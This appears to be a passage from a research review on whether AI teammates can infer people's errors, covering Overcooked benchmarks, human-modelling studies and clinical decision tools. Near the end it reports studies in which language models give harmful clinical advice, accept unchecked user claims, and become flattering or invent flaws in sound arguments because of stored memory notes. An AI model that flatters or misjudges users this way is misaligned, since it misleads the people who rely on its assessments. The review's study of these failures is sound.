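Twenty-five people then played with the *NestRL* agent and with PACE, the strongest of the existing methods. The pairs delivered the salad in 79.6% of games with *NestRL* and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). Results with *NestRL* improved over each set of five games, though some of the improvement may have come from people learning to follow the agent's lead. Results with PACE stayed flat. People also rated the *NestRL* agent as more adaptive.

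None of these players was mistaken, so the study can't show whether an AI that takes the lead would correct a person's error or cause one. *NestRL* also assumes that people adapt by reasoning about their partner, which they don't always do. The researchers cite a proof that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner, so some assumption about how people adapt is hard to avoid.

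## Do the benchmarks test the inference of errors?

The benchmarks mostly don't test whether an AI infers its partner's errors. A high score in Overcooked shows that the pair cooked well together, but the AI can earn one without working out what its partner gets wrong. It may follow a routine that suits almost anyone, or its partner may adapt to it. Newer benchmarks use more varied test partners and hide information from the players, which rules out some of these shortcuts. A direct test would need a partner whose error the researchers already know, and situations where the right move depends on that error.

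### Three ways to deliver seven soups

Suppose a player fills the pots well but tends to forget about finished soup. She plays one round with each of three AI partners, and each time the pair delivers seven soups, for 140 points.

An observant AI sees its human partner walk past a finished soup, predicts that she will do it again, and takes over the deliveries. A routine AI fetches a dish whenever a soup is nearly ready, whoever its partner is. A stubborn AI never delivers anything, so she eventually notices the waiting soup and starts delivering it herself.

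Only the observant AI inferred her error, but the score can't show this. Testing the three AIs with other partners would tell them apart. The routine AI would keep fetching a second dish for the same soup when paired with a player who delivers reliably, and the stubborn AI would score nothing with a scripted player that never delivers.

Yu and colleagues seem to have found something like the stubborn AI's result. In Coordination Ring, participants complained most about the two chefs blocking each other. Of the four agents, only the one trained with hidden-utility self-play (HSP) could make way, while the others couldn't free themselves once stuck. Yet all four had similar scores, presumably because people walked round the agents that wouldn't move. Yu and colleagues warn that people who want a high score may adapt to the AI, so the researchers also counted events such as onions passed across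 the counter.

### Who plays the other chef?

Researchers test AI chefs with cloned proxies, scripted players, other trained agents or real people.

A cloned proxy is easy to run, but it plays in fewer ways than people do. Yu and colleagues measured a player's share of the onions put in pots and of the soups delivered, both in each recorded human game and in games played by clones. In all three layouts they checked, the clones covered only a narrow part of the human range. These measurements describe how a pair divides the work rather than what either player gets wrong, so they can't show how many human errors the clones fail to reproduce.

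The experimenter knows exactly what a scripted partner does wrong, and the partner does it in every game. This made HSP's more than tenfold lead with the tomato script easy to interpret. But a script contains only the errors somebody thought of, and it usually can't learn from them.

Trained agents that the AI has never played with are easy to produce in large numbers. But if the same method produced the AI's training partners, the test partners may behave much like them. The test partners are also neural networks, so their mistakes may not resemble a person's.

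Real people make real human errors, but they also adapt and vary a lot, and the experimenter seldom knows why they did something. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, report that in their early trials, noise and differences between people made it very hard to learn anything without huge samples.

### Choosing partners who need different help

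In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for test partners whose tendencies are known but don't have to be scripted. (ZSC stands for zero-shot coordination, playing well with a partner you have never practised with.) As in HSP, each partner gets random rewards for events, but ZSC-Eval always includes the game's score in the reward and limits the number of rewarded events, to prevent sabotage and very unusual behaviour. These constraints keep the partners plausible but may also exclude some of the most damaging errors.

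The next step is to select partners that need different help. A chef who stands still and one who wanders about behave differently, but the AI should respond to both by cooking alone. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the partners' best responses instead of the partners themselves. They count how often each event happens in a best response's games, write the counts as a vector $\theta_i$, and look for a set of partners with a large determinant:

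$$\det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$$

If each vector is scaled to length one, the determinant for two partners is $1 - s^2$, where $s$ is the similarity of their best responses. It is 0 if both partners need the same help, 0.19 if $s$ is 0.9, and 1 if their best responses have nothing in common. Comparing partners by their best responses is useful for testing the inference of errors, because an AI gains nothing by telling two partners apart if it should treat them alike.

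ZSC-Eval also changes the score. It divides the return that the AI earns with a partner by the return of that partner's best response:

$$\frac{J(\pi, \pi_w)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_w), \pi_w)}$$

An AI that earns 60 points with a partner gets 0.75 if the best response to that partner would earn 80. If it earns 120 where the best response would earn 240, it gets only 0.5. A weak partner therefore no longer lowers the AI's result. However, the best response has trained with that particular partner, so it is already adapted to them when the game starts. An AI can fall short of it because it was slow to infer how the partner behaves or because it cooks badly, and the ratio doesn't distinguish these. An AI could also still score well by using one routine that suits every partner.

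To check the toolkit, Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by their scores with people and with three kinds of simulated partner. A correlation of 1 means the ranking with a simulated partner was identical to the ranking with people.

| Simulated test partners | Agreement with human ranking, Coordination Ring | Agreement with human ranking, Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
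| Cloned proxies | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The self-play agents were poor stand-ins for people in Counter Circuit. But the comparison covers only five methods, so swapping two adjacent methods in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.90. ZSC-Eval may also favour HSP, because HSP trains with partners similar to the ones it tests with, although HSP did rank first with people in Counter Circuit. The human scores include the effects of anything people did to make up for the AI's failings, so a benchmark that matches them doesn't necessarily measure inference.

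How well a benchmark separates the methods also depends on the kitchen. In ZSC-Eval's tests, the methods differed little in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where even self-play agents did well. Wang and colleagues got clearer differences by adding recipes and designing kitchens where the players have to interact more often.

### Unit tests for an AI chef

Knott and colleagues checked AI chefs with unit tests, like those programmers use to compare a program's result for one input with a known right answer. Each test puts the AI in a kitchen set up by hand, with a partner that behaves in a fixed way, and checks whether the AI does the obviously sensible thing within a time limit. They ran every test with several starting positions, because a trained agent may handle a dish on one counter and fail when the dish is on the next one.

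Some tests present an unusual kitchen, with a finished soup left on a counter, for example, or with the AI holding something useless. Others present an awkward partner:

- The partner blocks the dispenser that the AI needs. The AI should take the item from a counter instead.
- Both chefs hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it. The AI should put its own down.
- The partner insists on delivering a soup, and the AI is in the way. The AI should move.
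- The partner stops moving or acts at random. The AI should take over its jobs.

The researchers put the case of a player who has left the keyboard in a separate category, because an AI can't tell from a single moment that the player is gone. It would seem to need memory to pass this test.

Knott and colleagues compared agents trained with one clone, 20 clones, one hand-built planner, groups of planners, or a mix of ten clones and ten planners. The planners had adjustable human failings, such as pausing or looking only a few tasks ahead. Some agents began their training games from situations in human recordings. The researchers then measured each agent's average reward with 20 new partners, ten clones and ten planners.

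No trained agent passed more than 65% of the tests, and test results often didn't match the average reward. Starting from recorded situations raised pass rates in nearly every category, but the average reward stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners. Agents trained with the mixed group of partners earned a much higher average reward than those trained with the 20-clone group, but their test results were about the same. The whole gain in reward came from one of the four layouts, and Knott and colleagues suspect that it occurred because the new partners were the same kind of mix.

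They also gave the tests to the human models themselves:

| Player | Unusual kitchens | Awkward partners | Tests meant to need memory | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best clone for each layout | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Planner at its most capable settings | 86% | 95% | 75% | Not given |

The clones earned almost as much reward as the fitted planners but failed most of the tests, which is another reason to be careful with cloned proxies.

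In the last row, the planner passed 75% of the tests meant to require memory, even though it has essentially none (it uses the past only to detect when it is stuck and then make a random move). A chef who does whatever needs doing will take over from an absent partner without concluding that the partner is absent. So these tests usefully measure whether an AI can cope with a bad partner, but an AI can pass many of them without inferring anything.

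Knott and colleagues also discarded situations in which the right move was ambiguous. In one of their tests, the partner is holding a dish, so the AI should clearly fetch an onion. If the partner's hands were empty, fetching either an onion or a dish could be right, depending on how that partner likes to play. An AI most needs to know its partner in these ambiguous situations.

### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

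An agent can fail with a new partner because it has misjudged the partner or because the partner has led it into a situation it never practised. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that unfamiliar situations cause most of the failures in the original layouts. When a person leaves plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the publicly available 2019 agents, including the human-aware one, may stand in a corner or keep putting down and picking up the same onion, even though they still have everything they need to make soup.

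The researchers illustrate the problem with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has its own pair of bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which of the two lights up. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He could always win by checking whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses. But a Bob that trains with one Alice learns only the bulbs she uses, so he fails with an Alice who uses others. A Bob that trains with an Alice who presses buttons at random wins with every Alice, without learning anything about any particular one.

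To see how far this explains Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten in self-play with varied starting situations. They collected these situations by repeatedly pairing the agents with each other and saving every tenth state. No agent ever trained with another. These are the average scores:

| Layout | Ordinary training, with own copy | Ordinary training, with another agent | Varied starts, with own copy | Varied starts, with another agent |
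|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, agents already scored about as well with unfamiliar partners as with the partners they trained with. In the other layouts, training from varied starting states greatly improved scores with unfamiliar partners, even though the trained agents had no practice at adapting to anyone. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable as a benchmark for coordination with new partners.

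They overstate a little when they say varied starts nearly close the gap in every layout. A gap of 71 points remains in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit, though clashing conventions, such as which way to walk round the ring, could explain part of these gaps. The starting situations also came from games with the same agents that later served as test partners, which probably helped narrow the gap. Because all the partners were agents trained to score, the experiment provides less evidence about people who make mistakes.

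Gessler and colleagues propose OvercookedV2 as a replacement for the original benchmark. Each player sees only nearby squares, and some information, such as which recipe to cook, is available only in certain places. The designer can add randomness and channels for signals. In some kitchens, one cook has to demonstrate a recipe to the other, and in others, the pair must work out a way of communicating during the game. Gessler and colleagues report that training in more situations isn't enough for OvercookedV2, and that existing methods perform worst where agents have to adapt during play.

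This comes closer to testing inference about a partner, because an AI can learn some things only by interpreting what the partner does. But the AI still mostly has to infer information that the partner has, such as the recipe. To test whether an AI can infer errors, the benchmark would need partners who make them, such as one who habitually misreads the recipe.

### Adding language

In *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), language-model agents cook together by talking. According to *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026), the agents have separate resources and unequal knowledge, and the benchmark evaluates how they work as well as what they produce. Because their knowledge differs, an agent has something to find out about its partner, and it can ask in a message. But asking for missing information doesn't show that an agent could detect a mistake by a partner who stays silent or confidently gives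 the wrong answer.

In *DuoCook* (October 2026), a single model controls both cooks. It chooses an action for each cook in turn, using an image of the kitchen and text that describes what the other cook is doing and which square that cook is heading for. The best of five models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 35% of the orders, compared with 21% for a scripted player that knew where everything was. The benchmark is a hard test of planning and of reading an image, but Jiao and colleagues state that it doesn't test inference about an independent partner. A low score is therefore no evidence that a model misunderstands people.

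### Making human studies easier

Human studies are still rare, partly because they take a lot of work to build. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* presents two tools for building them. CoGrid lets researchers create grid games such as Overcooked and train agents in them. The Multi-User Gymnasium turns the same game into an online experiment, with instructions, a waiting room, player matching, surveys and a record of every move.

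The software can also run the game in each player's browser, so that a slow connection doesn't delay the player's own moves. When the other player's move arrives late, the browser repeats that player's last action in its place. If the actual move was different, the browser rewinds the game and replays it with the correct one. Running the game this way could matter a lot for research on errors, because a delayed keypress can look like a human mistake. The software has no text chat yet, so it can't be used for studies in which the players correct each other in words.

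The researchers demonstrated the tools in Cramped Room. After exclusions, 23 people each played 20 games with a fixed self-play agent, and 18 pairs of people played 20 games together. The human pairs improved steadily. Scores with the AI stayed flat, although the people gradually took over more of the deliveries. The researchers think the agent can do most of the work alone, so people's learning hardly affects the total score.

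The scores alone would not have shown the change in who delivered the soup. The researchers present these studies as demonstrations of the software, and they recruited the two groups separately, so the comparison with human pairs is only suggestive.

### A direct test

Researchers could turn unit tests into a test of inference by designing them in pairs. For example, a pair could use the same two-pot kitchen with two scripted partners who play alike, except that one always overlooks finished soup in the left pot and the other in the right pot. The AI plays with one of them until it has seen the error several times. The experimenter then resets the kitchen so that both pots hold finished soup and the AI and its partner stand halfway between them, each with a dish. The AI should go to the pot that its partner will overlook.

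An AI with no access to the partner's history faces the same kitchen in both versions. If it goes left with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ in one version and $1-q$ in the other, so its average is

$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

No fixed routine can do better than 50%, however well it copes with bad partners. The partner follows a fixed script, so it can't adapt to make up for the AI's mistakes. The reset has to be exact, because if one soup had visibly been waiting longer, the AI could guess the error from the state of the pot.

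The AI should also have to identify the error. Before the reset, it could assign probabilities to a list of options that includes "left pot", "right pot", "both" and "no error". Its score would be the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct option. Guessing evenly among four options scores $\log 0.25 \approx -1.39$, while giving the correct one 0.7 scores about −0.36. Giving it only 0.01 scores about −4.6, so the scoring heavily penalizes false confidence. Some partners should make no errors and others should make only one, to detect an AI that treats every mistake as a habit.

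For comparison, the researchers would train a second agent with the same partners but show it only the current state. This is fairer than wiping the first agent's memory during the test, because wiping it might disrupt the agent's behavior for unrelated reasons. They could also give the first agent a history from the other partner. If the agent uses that history, it should go to the wrong pot. Laidlaw and Dragan found that access to the past barely changed their agents' scores, but their test partner was a clone with few steady habits to detect.

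Even this test would identify only what the partner does, since a player who overlooks the left pot acts the same as one who dislikes using it. To test for the cause, the experimenter could flash a light above finished soup. A scripted player who is inattentive would then start using the left pot, but one who dislikes it would not, and the AI would have to revise its estimate accordingly.

With real people, the experimenter can create the error by giving a random half of the participants wrong information, such as an old price list, and explaining this afterwards. The AI then has to infer which list each participant received. Asking participants after each round what they believe would show who had already discovered the truth, so that the AI isn't marked wrong for noticing that they had.

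## What carries over to real human-AI work?

Agents trained in Overcooked can't do other jobs, but some of the methods for modelling people work elsewhere. One robot used a model of human caution to predict which cup a person would reach for, and an assistant in Minecraft helped people build houses without knowing the design. AI systems have also caught real mistakes at a puzzle table and in health clinics. They mostly relied on having the right answer or information about the subject, and there is still little evidence of an AI working out why a particular person keeps making mistakes.

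### Agents, methods and findings about people

An Overcooked agent's network takes in the state of a kitchen and chooses one of six actions, so it can't edit a document or move a robot arm. Gessler and colleagues found that an agent may fail even in the kitchen it trained in if someone leaves plates on the counters. No known study uses an Overcooked-trained agent for real work.

Methods are easier to reuse. An AI can apply Bayes' rule to a partner's actions in any job, provided someone supplies a list of things the partner might be doing and a model of how people do them. Training an AI alongside a model of people has also worked in Minecraft, though *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) needed a different learning algorithm.

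It is harder to say which findings about people hold outside these games. Participants in Carroll and colleagues' study learned to keep out of the AI's way, but they played with it only briefly. Someone who had to work with it every day might switch it off instead. Researchers also disagree about whether findings from games apply to robots, whose bodies may change how people treat them.

In *Two Many Cooks*, Rosero, Dinh and colleagues (2021) expect such findings to apply to real human-AI work. They planned a study of about 102 experienced players of Overcooked 2, the commercial sequel. Every participant's partner would be a hidden person, but half the participants would believe it was an AI, so any difference between the two groups would come from that belief. The paper describes only the plan, so it doesn't settle the disagreement about whether the findings apply.

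### A deleted line of code

Suppose a programmer and an AI are both editing the software for an online shop. The programmer deletes a check that stops customers from ordering more than ten of an item. She may have deleted the wrong line, or she may habitually delete any check that makes a test fail. She may also want to allow bulk orders, or wrongly believe that another file contains the same check. A spoiled soup in Overcooked can have the same kinds of causes, but several features of the game make them easier for an AI to investigate.

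In the kitchen, the AI knows that a soup is worth 20 points and can work out how many points an error loses. The shop has no such score. The number of tests the code passes is an unreliable substitute, because deleting the check might make every test pass and still cause trouble for the shop. To judge whether the deletion is a mistake, the AI needs to know if she wants bulk orders.

A chef also has only six actions, so the AI can compare each choice with all the alternatives. A programmer could make countless edits, and two that look different may do the same thing. The AI would need to understand what an edit does before judging whether it was an odd choice.

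A chef in Overcooked carries ingredients to a pot many times in a round, but a programmer may delete a particular kind of check only once a year. After a single deletion, the AI's conclusion depends mostly on what it assumed beforehand. It could look for a habit in the programmer's earlier edits, but those edits may come from projects with different rules.

Overcooked-style tasks usually show the whole kitchen on screen. In the shop, the sales team may have asked her for bulk orders over the phone, and the AI wouldn't know. She may also not know that the AI removed the other check an hour ago, in which case the AI caused her false belief that the check is still in place.

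Finally, a spoiled soup wastes only a few seconds, so the AI can let an error happen again while it learns. Letting the shop accept orders it can't fill does much more harm, but this AI can ask her instead. If a question takes a minute and an unnoticed error takes five hours to fix, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 300. However, an AI that asked that readily would mostly ask about edits she meant to make, and she might stop reading its questions.

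### Predicting people who avoid risk

Risk plays little part in standard Overcooked, because a correct soup always earns its points. In real work, people often must choose between a safe option and a riskier one that is better on average. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) tested whether a robot would work better with people if its model of them accounted for how they handle risk.

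Their baseline was noisy rationality, which is Boltzmann rationality applied to average rewards. If action $a$ leads to reward $R_k$ with probability $p_k$, then

$$R(a) = \sum_k p_k R_k, \qquad P(a) \propto \exp(\theta R(a))$$

Here $\theta$ sets how closely the person sticks to the best choice. The alternative was cumulative prospect theory, which Tian and colleagues used for distorted probabilities. In the full theory, people distort rewards as well:

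$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{\alpha} & R \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-R)^{\beta} & R < 0 \end{cases}$$

When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are below 1, differences between large amounts feel smaller than they are. When $\lambda$ is above 1, a loss feels bigger than an equal gain. The model distorts probabilities with the same curve $w(p)$ as in Tian and colleagues' work, with $\gamma$ setting the distortion, and uses a separate version of the curve for losses. The model ranks an action's possible results from best to worst. For gains, each result's weight is the amount by which it raises the distorted probability of doing at least that well. The weighted total then replaces $R(a)$ in the formula for $P(a)$.

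In the main task, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Because the unstable tower has the higher average, the probability of choosing the stable tower can never exceed one half under noisy rationality. With $\theta$ at 1, it is 0.27.

Prospect theory can reverse this prediction. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5, then 105 points feel like about 10.2, 20 points feel like 4.5, and a 20% chance feels like 25%. The unstable tower is then worth about 2.5 and the stable one 4.5, so the model gives a probability of 0.87 to choosing the stable tower.

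In an online survey of 50 people, most chose the stable tower. Ten people then built towers with a robot. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot that used noisy rationality and one with a robot that used prospect theory. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rationality robot predicted they would choose the unstable one, so it often reached for a cup that the person wanted. With the prospect-theory robot, pairs finished significantly faster, and the robot's hand travelled a shorter distance because it changed course less often. People also felt they worked more efficiently with this robot, but their preference for it fell just short of significance (p < .07).

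This is good evidence that a better model of people can improve teamwork, because the two robots had the same skills and differed only in what they expected people to do. But both robots applied a general model of people, so the one that expected caution would presumably have got in the way of anyone who built the unstable tower.

The researchers also surveyed 30 people, asking them to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, but stopping would make them late and bring a separate fine. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time, and the questions gave the odds, the record of previous cars, or no figures. Most people stopped in every version, although accelerating was better on average when the chance of red was 5%. When one option was clearly better, people chose it 93% of the time.

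Kwon and colleagues measured the mismatch between predicted and actual choices on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. In the driving survey, prospect theory scored −5.7 and noisy rationality −3.3, and the whole advantage came from the 5% case. In the online cup survey, prospect theory scored −8.7 and noisy rationality −1.3.

These differences are less impressive than they look, because the researchers fitted each model to the same choices they used to score it. Prospect theory has more parameters and can fit a preference for either option, whereas noisy rationality can't fit data in which most people choose the worse one. In a smaller but fairer test with 17 people, the researchers fitted the models to each person's route through one maze and used them to predict that person's route through another, and prospect theory still did better.

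People in the mazes also took some risks and avoided others. Twelve of the 17 gave up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, and 15 accepted a lower reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10, so at least ten did both. Giving too much weight to a 5% chance would explain both choices, which a general label such as "risk-averse" would not.

Prospect theory still doesn't separate mistakes from preferences. A driver might stop because she overestimates the chance of a red light, or because she knows the odds and prefers a guaranteed fine to the risk of a $500 ticket. The model has parameters for both, but different combinations of their values predict the same choice.

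*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later extended the idea to robots that learn what people want from their choices between uncertain results, such as routes with a small risk of collision. In preliminary experiments, allowing for prospect theory greatly reduced the penalty for wrong guesses about risk-sensitive users. A pilot study, *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), takes the same approach to tasks in which a person and a robot are in physical contact.

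### People change when an AI helps

People may make different errors once they have an AI teammate. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, analysed how 397 people searched for the best setting of two dials. Each dial had 24 positions, and the best position for one depended on the position of the other. Participants completed two searches alone, then two more in which an AI controlled the right-hand dial.

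The study tested two well-known biases. Framing is the tendency to react differently to the same result when it is described as a loss instead of a gain. Half the participants tried to collect points, and the other half tried to lose as few as possible. To test anchoring, the study showed half of each group the best possible score. This anchor is unusual because people can use it to judge when they can stop.

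On average, people tried 43 settings across the two searches they did alone and 30 across the two with the AI. Their combined score, adjusted for the difficulty of each search, fell from 3.72 to 3.61.

| Group | Change in settings tried with the AI | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Points as gains | −6.1 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Points as losses | −20.0 | −0.19 |
| Knew the best possible score | −6.4 | −0.12 |
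| Didn't know it | −19.1 | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who saw their points as losses cut their effort most, and their results suffered. Gurney and colleagues suspect that these people trusted the AI too much. Reduced effort can't fully explain the worse results, though, because people who didn't know the best score also cut back a lot without a significant drop in their results. Tiredness may have contributed to the drop in effort, since everyone worked alone first, but effort fell significantly from one search to the next only when the AI joined.

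The AI followed a simple search rule and didn't account for either bias, so the study doesn't test whether an AI can infer them. But it shows why recordings of people working alone may mislead an AI partner. In the shop, a programmer who carefully tests her own code might test less once she has an AI to help, and the AI would then rely on checks she no longer makes.

### Helping without knowing the goal

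In Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues' Minecraft task, a person can see the design of a house, and the AI has to infer it from what she builds. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible designs and over 20,000 possible actions, although the rules allow only a few actions at any moment. The task is an assistance game, in which both players share a reward but only the person knows what earns it.

A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The AI's network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. If it gives brick a probability of 0.7 in some position, placing a brick there gains $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points on average. If the probability were 0.4, placing the brick would lose 0.2 points on average, so the AI should wait. The AI also simulates how the person might respond to different actions.

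Separating prediction from planning in this way made a large difference. With a simulated person, a standard reinforcement-learning method built at most about 7% of the house, even after the researchers adjusted its training. It had learned to do very little because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. Laidlaw and colleagues' method built 27%, and the simulated person's own actions fell from 200 to 158.

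To train the assistant, the researchers needed a model of how people build, and they had the same problems as in Overcooked. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and were bad at predicting their actions. Clones predicted people well but built too slowly. After 20 minutes, the best clone had completed 71% of a house, compared with 95% for people. Adding planning to the clone raised this to 91% and made its predictions only slightly worse. Clones with a memory of earlier actions predicted people better than those without, which fits Laidlaw and Dragan's finding that players repeat themselves.

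After a practice round, sixteen people each built the same house several times, with the conditions in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, then removed the remaining extra blocks after the person broke one.

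That mistake was the assistant's. If the person instead puts a window in the wrong place, the assistant has to decide whether the window is part of the design. The simulated people in its training made some wrong moves, so it may have learned to allow for such mistakes. But participants could display the design as a transparent blueprint, which probably kept their own errors rare, and the researchers measured actions and ratings, not how the assistant handled those errors, so its success could come entirely from guessing designs well.

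Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training a coding assistant similarly. It would earn its reward when the finished code passed tests, including some the user couldn't see, so it would have a reason to look for bugs she had missed. In the shop, a hidden test might try to order 11 of an item. But whoever writes the test must decide whether that order should succeed, so the assistant would learn the test writer's view of bulk orders.

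### Warning someone before the mistake

Some systems watch people work with their hands and warn them about errors. *TanCRAFT* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) describes one for tangrams, puzzles in which people arrange seven flat pieces into a figure such as a fox. The system uses no robot, only a camera above the table that tracks the pieces. It works out which pieces already form the head or the body, then predicts the moving piece's path about a second ahead. If the piece is probably heading for a part of the figure that has no room left for its shape, the system warns the person.

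In a study with 20 people, each person made four figures, one with each kind of help:

| Help | Average mistakes | Finished within four minutes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.90 | 45% | 194 seconds |
| Warning after a mistake | 1.95 | 50% | 173 seconds |
| Warning before a mistake | 0.90 | 70% | 149 seconds |
| Tone that grew louder as a mistake became likelier | 0.75 | 70% | 170 seconds |

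Early warnings led to significantly fewer mistakes than late ones or none. The system couldn't move any pieces, so its skill at building figures can't explain the improvement. The researchers also tested its predictions on recordings made without early warnings. It anticipated 77% of the 96 mistakes, but only 45% of its warnings were correct, which means about 74 correct warnings and 90 false alarms. Its combined score for catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms was 0.57, much higher than the 0.38 of the best competing methods.

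This is one of the clearest tests of error prediction, but the correct pieces for each part of the figure are known in advance, so the system never has to infer whether the person wants something else. It also predicts where the person's hand is going without estimating what they believe, so it would give the same warning to someone who had misread the instructions as to someone who wasn't looking.

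*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) tested the reverse situation, in which a robot detects its own errors from a co-worker's reactions. In a study with 28 people, the robot detected errors faster than one that waited for people to report them, and participants rated it a better teammate.

### Language models that check people's work

The largest tests come from health clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses the language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician can ignore, and red for a warning the clinician must read before continuing. The researchers, some of whom work for the clinic company or OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits.

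Independent doctors reviewed the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Patients' own reports didn't differ significantly. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group.

Finding an error did not ensure that the clinician would correct it. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. When the developers tried checking notes just before a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and felt uncomfortable changing it. People also ignored the red warnings when there were too many.

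Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Clinicians may have become better at medicine, or just better at writing notes that avoided warnings, since leaving out vital signs was enough to trigger one.

A later randomised trial of the tool covered nearly 10,000 visits. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinician who thought a baby had a cold until a yellow warning prompted her to check his heart. She heard a sound that suggested a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed the defect. A panel of doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. Treatment failures fell by 23%, but they were so rare that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

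Advice can also introduce errors. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study in 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those cases, though a later review found no resulting harm to patients.

These studies show that a language model can help people make fewer errors. They don't show whether it helps by inferring the clinician's habits or by applying medical knowledge, because the tool can compare the notes with good practice without knowing anything about the clinician. Medical knowledge alone also doesn't make a good checker. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader helps only if it and the clinician fail on different cases. Suppose a clinician misses 10 cases in 100. An AI that misses 20 different cases could catch all of her errors, even though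 it is less accurate than she is, but an AI that misses the same 10 would catch none.

An AI that works with people also has to question what they tell it. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) reports a type of failure in which an agent accepts a user's imprecise description of a device even though it could check the description with a tool. If the programmer says that another file limits orders to ten, the AI should open that file before accepting her explanation.

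*The Memory Trap* (2026) comes closest to isolating the ability to spot a person's errors. It tests whether notes saved from earlier, harmless interactions change how language models judge a user's maths, arguments and poems. Notes that encouraged empathy made the models more lenient. One model, Sonnet-5, preferred the user's weaker poem in 84% of pairs, up from 52.5% without notes. Notes that encouraged rigour made the models stricter. Sonnet-5 claimed to find flaws in 64.5% of sound arguments when given these notes, whereas no model did so in more than 4% without them.

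Only the notes differed, so the models' general ability can't explain these changes. This is a problem for any partner that learns a person's habits, because it has to remember something about that person. A note that the programmer likes encouragement could make the AI less likely to mention the deleted check, and a note that she values rigour could make it object to edits that are fine.
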